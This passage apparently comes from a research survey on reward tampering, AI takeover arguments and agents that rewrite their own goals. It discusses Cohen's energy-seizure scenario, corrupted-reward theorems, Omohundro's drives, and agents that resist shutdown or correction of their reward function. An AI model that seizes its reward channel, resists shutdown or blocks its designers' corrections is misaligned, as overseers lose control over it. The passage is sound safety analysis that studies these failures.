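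The length of the future matters as much as the loss from a failed trial. For a one-step trial with $T$ steps left, the agent needs odds of only $4/T$ for the signal hypothesis against the world hypothesis. That is 1 to 25 at 100 steps and 1 to 250,000 at a million. Under AIXI's weighting by simplicity, the signal hypothesis has these odds if it is about 4.6 or 18 bits longer than the world hypothesis, respectively. Each doubling of the horizon offsets one more bit of prior bias. A bias that stops a short-sighted agent from running the trial might therefore fail to stop a more far-sighted one, although the gap for a chess program could be far more than 18 bits.

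### From an experiment to a contest over energy

Once the experiment has refuted the world hypothesis, the agent tries to maximise the number its camera records. Cohen's fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably gain the power to control that number despite any interference. His sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible.

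The agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that humans would have to compete with it for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". In the interview, Cohen says that the agent would act to raise its chance of permanent maximum reward even from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. It has no other use for energy, so it would act for even the smallest gain. The 2022 argument also addresses Hutter's doubt in 2005 that hacking its feedback would help AIXI survive, because the agent in that argument hacks its feedback and then uses everything it has to survive.

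The step from securing the camera to taking all the energy needs more support. An agent that already has a $1 - 10^{-6}$ chance of keeping its reward can raise that chance by at most one in a million, so starting a fight would be irrational if its chance of losing were greater than that. The argument therefore requires the agent to be almost certain to win. It is more convincing at an earlier stage, when people might still switch the agent off and are the largest threat to its reward.

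Cohen thinks other advanced systems could not hold such an agent in check if they were reward maximisers too. The most capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument does not apply to overseers that do not want reward.

### When the agent wants the true reward

Building an agent that wants what the reward is supposed to measure, and uses the signal only as information, may not avoid these problems. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that such an agent can still do very badly.

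Their model adds one component to the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem. Each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The corruption can come from an accident, a bug in the reward program, or deliberate tampering. In one of their examples, a household robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands under the shower, because the water shorts out the sensor that measures its reward. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than a policy that knew the true rewards from the start. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds it might be in.

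Their no-free-lunch theorem covers the case in which every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. For any policy $\pi$, in the class $\mathcal M$ of all such worlds,

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \text{Reg}(\mathcal M, \check\pi)$$

No policy can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy there is.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of $x$ becomes $1 - x$ and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least true reward that any policy could collect in the original world over $t$ steps, and let $G$ be what this agent collects. In the mirror world the agent collects $t - G$ and the best policy collects $t - m$. The agent's regret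 is therefore $M - G$ in the original world and $G - m$ in the mirror world. These add up to $M - m$, which is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Applying this to the world where $M - m$ is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the can-collecting robot that can trip its own sensor observes a reward of 0.8 per step for collecting cans and 1 for waving its gripper. If both numbers are accurate, waving is better by 0.2. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0.2 for cans and 0 for waving, so collecting cans is better by 0.2. A robot that splits its time equally loses 0.1 per step compared with the best policy in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss in both.

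As Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge, the theorem is unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They therefore add assumptions that make the problem much easier. The designers guarantee that some states are safe, and at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Even so, for any $q$ above 1 there are classes of worlds in which an agent that maximises observed reward does almost as badly as possible, and so does an agent that maximises expected true reward and treats what it observes as evidence. With $n$ risky states, each agent's worst-case regret is $1 - 1/n$ per step, or 0.99 if there are 100 such states.

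The evidence-based agent fails because, after visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best given its prior beliefs. The class also contains a world that produces exactly the same observations, but where this state has the lowest true reward and some unpromising state has the highest. Corrupting two states is enough to create such a world. Since this is a worst-case result, an agent with accurate prior beliefs could still do well on average. The agent cannot tell which of its observations are wrong, but unlike the one in Cohen's argument, it has no wish to deceive itself.

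### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a shower breaks a robot's reward sensor so that it shows a high reward, nothing the robot observes elsewhere can contradict that reading. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about the rewards of states it is not in. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

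Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. From each state it receives the same report, that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The report must be right, because it could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary learner would observe only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second. It could rule out that the first is worth 1 and the second 0, but three possibilities would remain.

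In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it receives reports about that state from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q = 2$, five sources are enough, because at most two can be wrong and the other three will agree. If every state meets this condition and the agent can reach all of them, it can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time. If it then maximises true reward, its regret per step falls towards zero.

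Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to several ways of teaching values. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption. An agent that learns from stories could meet it, because in almost any state it can hear a story about almost any other. An agent that receives careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory could also meet it. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers what people want from what they do, is a borderline case because people's actions in one state mostly give information about nearby states. In one example, the agent misreads a human's actions in a state, concludes that the human likes that state, and stays there indefinitely.

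Decoupled feedback helps only an agent that is already trying to maximise true reward. An agent that wanted favourable reports would have a reason to corrupt every source. The model also assumes that reports are about the states they describe and that most of them are accurate. This is another form of the world hypothesis, which Cohen argues observation alone can't establish. A majority vote also can't correct an error that all the sources share, such as a bias in the stories people choose to tell.

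### Learning what to value

The evidence-based agent needs a rule for how observations bear on its goal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave a general form for such agents, known as value learners. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains it, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it as its history of actions and observations grows. When it considers a possible future, it scores that future with the utility functions that would be credible if the future came about:

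$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ ranges over the possible future histories, each including everything that has happened so far. For example, a drone might have to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. If the drone sees the customer at work, it should assign a higher probability to the utility function that favours delivery there. The designers have to supply $P(U \mid h)$, the rule for what counts as evidence for each utility function, and choosing that rule is most of the difficulty.

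An agent has good reason to want this sort of learning. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends a standard result about the value of information and proves that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. But Dewey's formula can give the agent a reason to influence what it learns. The formula scores each future with the utility functions that would be credible in that future, so the agent may prefer futures in which the evidence points to an easy goal. Armstrong (2015) named his paper, *Motivated Value Selection*, after this manipulation. He considers it fully solvable for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but cautions that nobody yet knows how to build general agents with the features his solution needs.

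*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent that can manipulate its own learning process may choose a plan that is certain to be worse according to every reward function it is considering. Suppose the candidates are A and B. An honest plan scores 0.5 on A and 1 on B, and leads the agent to learn that A is correct, so the agent values the plan at 0.5. A manipulative plan scores 0.4 on A and 0.9 on B, but leads the agent to learn that B is correct, so the agent values it at 0.9. The agent therefore chooses the manipulative plan, even though the honest one scores higher on both A and B.

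*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proposes to deal with this problem by restricting the agent's actions. In Everitt and Hutter's setup, the agent takes one action and receives one reward. A principal, who may be a person or a program, has the true utility function $u^*$, observes the resulting state $s$, and gives out an inner reward equal to $u^*(s)$. The agent receives only the observed reward $r$, which may differ from the inner reward if the agent has tampered with its sensors.

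The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ covers what will happen, including $B(r \mid s)$, the probability of observing reward $r$ in state $s$. $C$ covers which utility function is the true one, and it implies a probability $C(r \mid s)$ that the true utility of $s$ is $r$. The value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

This agent uses reward purely as evidence about its utility function. After observing $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The expected utility of $s$ is then $r$, so the whole formula reduces to expected observed reward. Without a further constraint, the agent would tamper with its reward signal just as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

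The constraint allows the agent to take an action only if $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward and every state that could result. Suppose a chess-playing agent can receive a reward of 1, 0 or −1 and has no idea which positions are wins. It gives each reward a probability of one third under $C$. If it rigged its sensor to report a win, it would be certain under $B$ of observing a 1. The two probabilities would differ, so the constraint rules out rigging the sensor. For the same reason, it would usually rule out holding a piece of paper in front of the camera, even if the agent gave the signal hypothesis a 4% chance.

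For the actions that remain, the formula simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward has disappeared, and the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about $u^*$ in any particular direction, but it can still learn from what it observes after acting. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, you should learn that there is milk in the fridge from seeing it, not from deciding to look.

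The result depends on three assumptions. $B$ and $C$ must agree whenever the sensors are working properly, at least one action must satisfy the constraint, and the sensors must stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. The robot in the shower violates the third, since it can break its sensor by accident. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify $C$ robustly so that it agrees with $B$. A real system would also have to tolerate small mismatches between the two. Because the underlying formula still amounts to expected reward, any tolerance would leave the agent some incentive to exploit it.

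### Cohen's remedies and his doubts about them

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid tampering, and Cohen goes through their weaknesses in the interview with Hear This Idea.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a version of the original ambiguity. The agent sees a record of what people did and tries to infer their aim. They may have aimed to bring about good results, but their actions also reliably entered a record of human-like behaviour into the machine. An agent that took producing that record to be their aim would seize control of it. Cohen thinks an agent might find this explanation less plausible from the start than the signal hypothesis about reward, so the danger may be smaller.

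If an agent is myopic, meaning it cares only about the next few rewards, an experiment sacrifices a lot of reward relative to what it can gain. In the worked example, an agent with five steps left needs a probability of 44% before it makes a one-step trial. Cohen worries that an agent that cares only about the reward it gets before a timer goes off could break the timer, so that the period never ends. The safe limit therefore depends on how quickly the agent could break the timer, which may take much less time than taking over the world. He suggests combining myopia with isolation. An operator enters a sealed room with the agent, which cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens, though it can still learn from earlier sessions. The agent might manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards, but it would have no reason to send the operator out to act in the world afterwards.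 The drawback is that the agent can be useful only through what the operator understands and takes out of the room.

A risk-averse agent judges each plan by the worst outcome predicted by any model of the world that fits its experience reasonably well. For an unprecedented plan such as seizing the camera, at least one of these models is likely to predict disaster. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it, and over time it does at least as well as the mentor. How much better it could do depends on how pessimistic it is. Cohen had trouble making the idea work in practice, but he praises RAMBO, a system by Marc Rigter and colleagues that trains a policy against a deliberately pessimistic model of its environment.

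He prefers imitation learning, in which the system predicts what a person would do and does that. No human has ever taken over the world, so a system that did so would be making an obvious prediction error. He acknowledges that some safety researchers disagree. The drawback is that a perfect imitator is no more capable than the people it imitates, so developers have an incentive to build more capable systems.

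Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation as a compromise between imitation and maximisation. A quantiliser imitates a person on a particularly good day, for instance by choosing only among the best 10% of the things the person might do. Everitt and colleagues tested a simpler version, which chooses at random among all the states with high observed reward, in a small grid with one corrupt tile. A standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The best quantiliser had almost the same observed reward, but its true reward was 0.77, with large differences between runs. Everitt and colleagues also proved that a quantiliser's regret is at most about 0.06 per step if high rewards are common and no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt. These results depend on good options far outnumbering corrupt ones, which may not be true for an agent that can find many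 ways to tamper.

Cohen doubts the imitation part. A sensible model of human behaviour is never completely certain, so it might assign a one-in-a-million probability to actions that no human would take. A quantiliser that picks from the best trillionth of predicted behaviour can then choose those actions freely, which in effect makes it a maximiser again. He suggests an imitator that assigns probability only to actions it is confident a human would take and asks for more demonstrations when it is unsure.

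## Would an agent that can rewrite its own goals do so?

An agent that can access its own code could change its goal as well as its inputs. A reward maximiser that replaced its goal early might lose interest in the reward signal before taking control of it. Most writers on the subject expect a capable agent to keep its goal, largely because of Omohundro's argument for goal preservation. How well that argument works depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge a future in which its utility function has changed.

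### Omohundro's argument and its exceptions

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He thinks almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption. A change to an agent's software affects everything it does afterwards, so a faster algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence, while a subtle change to its goal does harm for just as long, judged by its current goal.

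Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a book-loving agent that takes an arsonist's suggestion and adopts the goal of burning books. It would then work against everything it used to want. An agent that foresees this will refuse the change, since the way to get the most utility is to "maximize your utility, not some other utility".

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function has a physical form. An agent's utility might depend on its own stored utility function, for example on how long that function has the value zero, and such an agent does best by rewriting that function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 6 if a rival leaves it alone and 3 if the rival attacks. If the agent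 gives itself a desire for costly revenge and shows the rival its new code, the rival may decide not to attack. Preventing the attack is worth 3 by the agent's original goal, so the agent makes the change.

Omohundro calls these "odd cases". That seems fair for the first two, but an agent that deals with others who can inspect its code might face the third fairly often.

### Rewriting only after a proof

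Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already built goal preservation into a theoretical design. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a routine that searches for proofs. The proofs use axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility function, which is typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The routine looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The machine switches at time $t_1$ only if it has proved that

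$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switch} = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switch} = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine and $Env$ is the state of its environment. The left side is the utility of handing control to the replacement program, and the right side is the utility of continuing as before. Continuing includes searching for better replacements, so the machine switches only if switching now has higher utility than searching further. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every switch is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

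The machine may rewrite almost all of itself, including its utility function, but it must first prove that the new function is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber considers a "bogus" utility function that would assign large rewards in the near future. The machine wouldn't adopt it, because those rewards don't increase utility as measured by its current function.

The rule doesn't stop the machine from pursuing reward in a way its designers would dislike. Schmidhuber mentions "uninteresting environments" where the most rewarding course is to repeat one pleasure-centre-activating action forever, as quickly as possible. A Gödel machine in such an environment may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because none of it brings in any more reward. The machine would then be less intelligent, but it would still have followed its original goal.

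Hibbard turned goal preservation into a short theorem. He wanted to know whether an agent built with his remedy for self-delusion might undo it by rewriting its utility function. In his model, a policy responds to each history $h$ with an action $a'$ and a policy $\pi'$ to use from then on. Its value is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

The same $u$ appears at every step, however often the policy changes. In Proposition 4, Hibbard states that the best policy always chooses itself as its successor. He proves this by supposing that some other successor would be strictly better after a certain history. That successor would then have to be better after at least one possible next observation, where its choice would need to have a higher value than the best policy's choice. But the best policy already makes the highest-valued choice after every history, so no such successor exists.

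The proposition assumes a constant discount factor and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. It also assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, which rules out Omohundro's deterrence case. Hibbard notes that the result is not specific to agents with model-based utility functions. Reward maximisers therefore have the same reason to keep their goal.

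Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its predictions, although Proposition 4 might seem to rule this out. The agent does so by learning from what it has already observed, which his framework includes. He says it can't judge a new way of predicting by looking forward, because it would have to use its existing predictions to do so.

### Three ways to value a changed future

In Hibbard's formula, the agent judges every future by its present utility function. In a 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues asked what happens if designers build an agent that judges the future differently.

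"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" uses two models, and in both, each action has two parts. In the policy model, $a_t = (b_t, \pi_{t+1})$, where $b_t$ is what the agent does in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy it will use next. In the utility model, $a_t = (b_t, u_{t+1})$, where $u_{t+1}$ is the agent's next utility function, which determines its later behaviour. The agent leaves itself unchanged by picking the policy or utility function it already has. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because an agent can learn while following one fixed rule for turning histories into actions. A Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock does modify itself.

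The two models are similar because an agent can bring about any change in its behaviour by changing its goal. For any ordinary policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 if the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Both models let the agent make any change at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but a guarantee that such an agent will behave well also covers agents with fewer options.

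The main assumption, modification-independence, is that the utility functions and the agent's beliefs may depend on what it does in the world and observes, but not on the changes it makes to itself. Although designers might prefer a utility function that punishes all self-modification, Everitt and colleagues want to avoid this because some changes are useful, such as one that makes the agent compute faster while acting in essentially the same way. A utility function that allowed exactly the useful changes would be hard to write.

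Let $h_k$ be the history of world actions and inputs up to step $k$. An agent choosing at step $t$ could value its options in three ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Big] \\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Big]
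\end{aligned}
$$

The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ shows how the agent predicts its own later actions. Under "present", it assumes that its present policy will choose all of them. Under "actual", it accounts for every change it makes, so each action comes from the policy that will be running at that time. The subscript on $u$ shows which utility function the agent uses to score future steps. A hedonistic agent uses the one it will have at each step, and the other two agents use the one they have now.

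### What each agent does

Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. Suppose it installs a utility function that returns 1 for every history, and keeps it. Every term in the sum is then 1, and the total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value possible, whatever the agent does in the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its later versions will act, because the new function returns 1 for anything they do.

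The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, according to Theorem 15. Consider two policies that differ only in one self-modification, made after one particular history. The agent expects the same later actions from both, and neither its beliefs nor its utility function depend on the modification, so it assigns both policies the same value. (For simplicity, the theorem covers only policies that ignore past modifications.) The agent has no motive to change its goal, but also no reason to avoid a change that would wreck its performance. Everitt and colleagues say that designers who picture an agent as separate from its world will typically build one like this.

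Theorem 16 states that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step:

- Some optimal policy never modifies itself and ignores past modifications. The best value still achievable therefore depends only on what has happened in the world.
- Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some input. The agent gives every possible input a positive probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy.
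- An agent that acts optimally won't choose the inferior successor. Its next version therefore acts optimally as well, and the same reasoning applies at the following step.

This improves on Hibbard's result, which showed only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification. Everitt and colleagues observe that this is true even of ignorant agents, since an agent indifferent to self-modification can also choose never to change. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it chooses between equally good actions. The agent may still rewrite its code, but only in ways that are no worse by its original goal.

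The guarantee holds only "on-policy", for the actions that the agent actually takes. A chess agent that never opens by advancing its rook's pawn could adopt a successor that plays terribly after that opening. This does no harm in the model, where the situation never arises, but on a real machine a hardware fault or an outsider could cause that move to be played.

Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological". They measure performance by the original utility function, with correct predictions of how the agent's later versions will act, and a realistic agent maximises exactly this. The theorem adds that the agent's later versions keep making optimal choices too, but it can't show that an intelligent agent would be realistic. More intelligence should help an agent predict the effects of changing itself, and so avoid the ignorant agent's mistake, but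 it doesn't determine which utility function the agent uses to judge those effects.

Designers often make an agent try random actions so that it learns more about the world. Everitt and colleagues warn that even a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects. This could make a reward maximiser less likely to tamper with its reward. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, for example, might never use the delusion box if it had deleted its exploration routine.

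### When the agent makes small mistakes

Theorem 16 needs an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short. One kind, the $\epsilon$-optimiser, chooses imperfectly, with errors of at most $\epsilon$. If it can modify itself, the value it may have lost by step $t$ is, in the worst case and up to a constant factor,

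$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss can grow exponentially because discounting gives distant harm little weight. A loss of $x$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}x$ at the start, so the agent can accept a change that will ruin it much later while making an error of less than $\epsilon$ today. With a discount factor of 0.9, the most the agent could achieve is 10. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a thousandth of that, the limit on the loss, $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, reaches 10 after about 66 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same proportional error, this takes about 690 steps.

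Self-modification is less dangerous when an agent's knowledge is imperfect than when its choices are. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. These agents may do worse than they should, but self-modification doesn't make the problem grow, because they refuse any change that looks harmful and they judge harm nearly correctly. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the worst-case loss is about 0.2 out of 10 for an error in the utility function and about 1.7 for an error in the beliefs.

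These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that nobody steps in to correct the agent. Still, their result weakens any confident forecast about what a reward maximiser would want after rewriting itself for a long time. It might drift away from pursuing reward, as it might from any other goal.

### The three agents at the chessboard

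Consider a program that receives a reward of 1 for each game of chess it wins, with a discount factor of 0.9. It has three options, each of which takes effect immediately. It can play honestly and win 0.6 games per step. It can seize the reward channel and receive 1 per step, but then it has no time for chess. Or it can change its utility function to one that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to try in its games and would win 0.1 games per step by luck.

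A constant amount per step is worth ten times that amount in total, so the scores are as follows.

| Original goal | Agent | Play honestly | Seize the channel | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Realistic | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Reward | Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reward | Ignorant | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Games won | Realistic | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Games won | Hedonistic | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Games won | Ignorant | 6 | 0 | 6 |

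The ignorant agent gives rewriting a 6 because it expects to keep playing honestly afterwards. It sees no downside to the rewrite, and would see none if it combined it with seizing the channel.

In this example, the realistic agent never rewrites its goal, whether it wants reward or wins. Everitt and colleagues conclude the same about their chess-playing agent, which would not use the command that resets its utility function if it had realistic values.

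The realistic agent's choice about the reward channel depends entirely on its goal. Seizing the channel is the worst of its three options if it wants to win games, and the best if it wants reward.

### Keeping the goal and seizing the signal

A reward maximiser can protect its goal and still take over its reward signal, because both get it more reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theorem doesn't cover an agent that alters the chess program to give reward without a win. Such an agent keeps the same utility function and changes only the input to it.

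So goal preservation does not protect against reward tampering, and may even make it worse. An agent that kept its goal after seizing the reward channel would go on defending the channel for as long as anything threatened its future reward, while an agent that soon lost interest in reward would have no reason to defend it.

In his talk, Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is to make the register as large as possible, the robot can increase the number directly instead of playing chess, and it doesn't need to change its utility function to do so. Omohundro says the problem disappears if the utility function refers to what the designers want to happen in the world. This matches the table, where seizing the channel is worthless to a realistic agent that wants to win games, but the table assumes that the agent has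 such a goal.

His view that agents would protect their measurements of utility from corruption needs a similar qualification. An agent that wants to win games has reason to keep its count of wins accurate, because a false count could mislead it. For the robot that wants a large register, increasing the number isn't corruption, and the robot would want to protect the register from anyone who might reset it.

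A reward maximiser can also lose its reason to keep its goal. If the channel it has seized would deliver a reward of 1 forever with no further attention, the agent's later choices don't affect its reward, and it could rewrite its goal without losing anything. Theorem 16 allows this because the rewrite is harmless by the original utility function. Schmidhuber's machine is in much the same position when it deletes software it no longer needs. But if there is any chance that the channel will fail or that someone will take it back, the agent benefits from having a later version that still cares about reward.

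### Is the hedonistic agent incoherent?

The hedonistic chess agent looks confused. It supposedly wants to win, yet it chooses to become an agent that doesn't care about winning. The confusion disappears if its goal is described differently. Let a full history $H$ record the agent's changes to its utility function as well as the events in the world, and define

$$W(H) = \sum_{k \geq 1} \gamma^{k-1}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)$$

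$W$ ranks full histories in a single, fixed way, scoring a history highly if the agent evaluates its situation highly at each step. A hedonistic agent that predicts its own actions correctly is an ordinary maximiser of expected $W$, so it can compare any two options and its preferences don't run in a circle. It differs from a realistic agent because $W$ depends on self-modifications, a dependence that the assumption of modification-independence rules out. It therefore resembles Omohundro's first exception, the agent whose utility depends on its own stored utility function.

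The hedonistic formula doesn't include the agent's present utility function $u_t$. It scores even the current step with the function the agent is about to have, so winning at chess was never this agent's goal. If every utility function is available, two hedonistic agents with the same beliefs rank their options identically, even if one starts with a utility function that rewards winning and the other with one that rewards losing. Their starting functions matter only if something limits the changes they can make.

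Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become rational because others can exploit irrational ones, making them lose resources without any benefit by their own values. This argument counts against the ignorant agent, which is indifferent to rewrites, so the arsonist could pay it a penny to adopt a goal that reduces its expected score from 6 to 1. The hedonistic agent would also accept a rewrite, but it would gain by its own standard, $W$. Avoiding exploitation therefore gives an agent no reason to be realistic rather than hedonistic.

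That leaves the choice to whoever builds the agent, or to whatever process shapes it. Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic type with reinforcement learning, because they think of a reinforcement learner as built to optimise its utility of the moment at every step. But their example of a realistic agent is a chess program that also maximises reward, so receiving rewards does not determine how an agent values changes to itself.

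A realistic reward maximiser, which ranks its options by the reward it will receive, has a reason to take the channel, but a hedonistic agent can satisfy itself by rewriting its goal instead. In the table the two routes tie at 10, but any delay, risk or loss of reward in seizing the channel makes rewriting the better option. If taking control meant ten steps without reward, as in the earlier example, it would be worth about 3.5, against 10 for an immediate rewrite. Evidence that an agent would rewrite its own goal is therefore a reason to doubt that it would seize the channel.

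### After every outcome scores 1

Once the chess program has installed the function that always returns 1, we can no longer infer much from its score about what it will do next. Everitt and colleagues describe two possibilities. The program might try only to survive so that it keeps getting high scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might be indifferent to being shut down. They leave open exactly when each would happen. Their model includes no way to shut the agent down and no outsiders who can change its code, so the answer depends on how one adds them.

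Suppose first that the function gives a 1 to every possible future, including those in which the program has stopped running. Every option is then worth 10, so the program's behaviour depends on how its code breaks ties. It might repeat the first move on its list, act at random or keep playing chess. It has no reason to resist being switched off or to avoid doing harm.

If a future in which the program is off counts as 0, the risk of shutdown lowers its expected score. With a 1% chance of shutdown after each step, that score is $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.99)$, or about 9.2. Removing the risk would bring the score back to 10, so the program now has a motive to protect itself, like Ring and Orseau's survival agent.

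Everitt and colleagues write that the chess agent need only make sure that nobody restores its old utility function. That is right if the agent still judges the future hedonistically, because the restored function would score honest play at 0.6 per step instead of 1. But if the agent judges the future by its current utility function, as a realistic agent would, even a future with the old function restored scores 1 at every step, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

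A realistic reward maximiser that has seized its reward channel doesn't have this range of possible attitudes. Its goal still refers to a physical signal, so it loses reward by its own standard whenever somebody cuts the signal off.

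## Must a stable agent resist changes to its reward function?

Designers seldom get a reward function right the first time, so they expect to correct it later. If an agent judges the future by its present goal and correctly predicts how its later versions will act, it has a reason to keep that goal, and could resist its designers' corrections. In work on reward tampering published in 2019 and revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues looked for agents that would have no reason either to alter their reward function or to stop people from updating it.

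### How to read a causal influence diagram

Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, which shows a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows. A square is one of the agent's decisions, a diamond is a quantity the agent tries to maximise, and a circle is anything else that matters, such as the state of a room. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow runs into a square from something the agent knows when it makes that decision.

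An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a diamond. The can-collecting robot can trip the sensor in its bin, and the sensor affects its reward, so the sensor lies on such a path. Hot weather may also affect the reward, because people drink more soda, but no arrow leads from the robot to the weather. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives an informal test for the same idea. The test is whether the agent's choice would matter if it could choose its influence on the sensor separately from all its other influences.

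For diagrams with a single decision, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that an agent has no reason to control an item that lies on no such path, whatever probabilities are attached to the arrows. If the item does lie on such a path, *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows only that at least one choice of probabilities gives the agent a reason to control it. In the example used to prove this, each item on the path copies the one before it. A decision of 1 produces a utility of 1 and a decision of 0 produces a utility of 0, so the agent has a reason to control everything in between. With other probabilities, the same arrows may carry no influence. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a diagram only to show that an instrumental goal is absent.

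They also use the rule that if every path from a thing to the diamonds passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that thing is to make it more informative. For example, a robot gains from wiping its camera lens only because it will make better choices afterwards.

### A reward function that can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state. There is no way to define tampering in this model, because the reward function is part of the definition of the task, and the right behavior is whatever earns the most reward. Making the computer that calculates the rewards part of the state doesn't help, because a state in which the agent has hacked the computer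 has a high reward, and the model contains nothing to compare that reward with.

Everitt and colleagues supply the missing comparison by splitting the reward function from the rest of the world. The observed reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of everything else and $\Theta_t$ is the setting of the reward function that is running at that step. The agent's actions can change $\Theta_t$, because it is a physical part of the world. A separate and fixed setting, $\Theta_*$, stands for the reward function that the designers intended.

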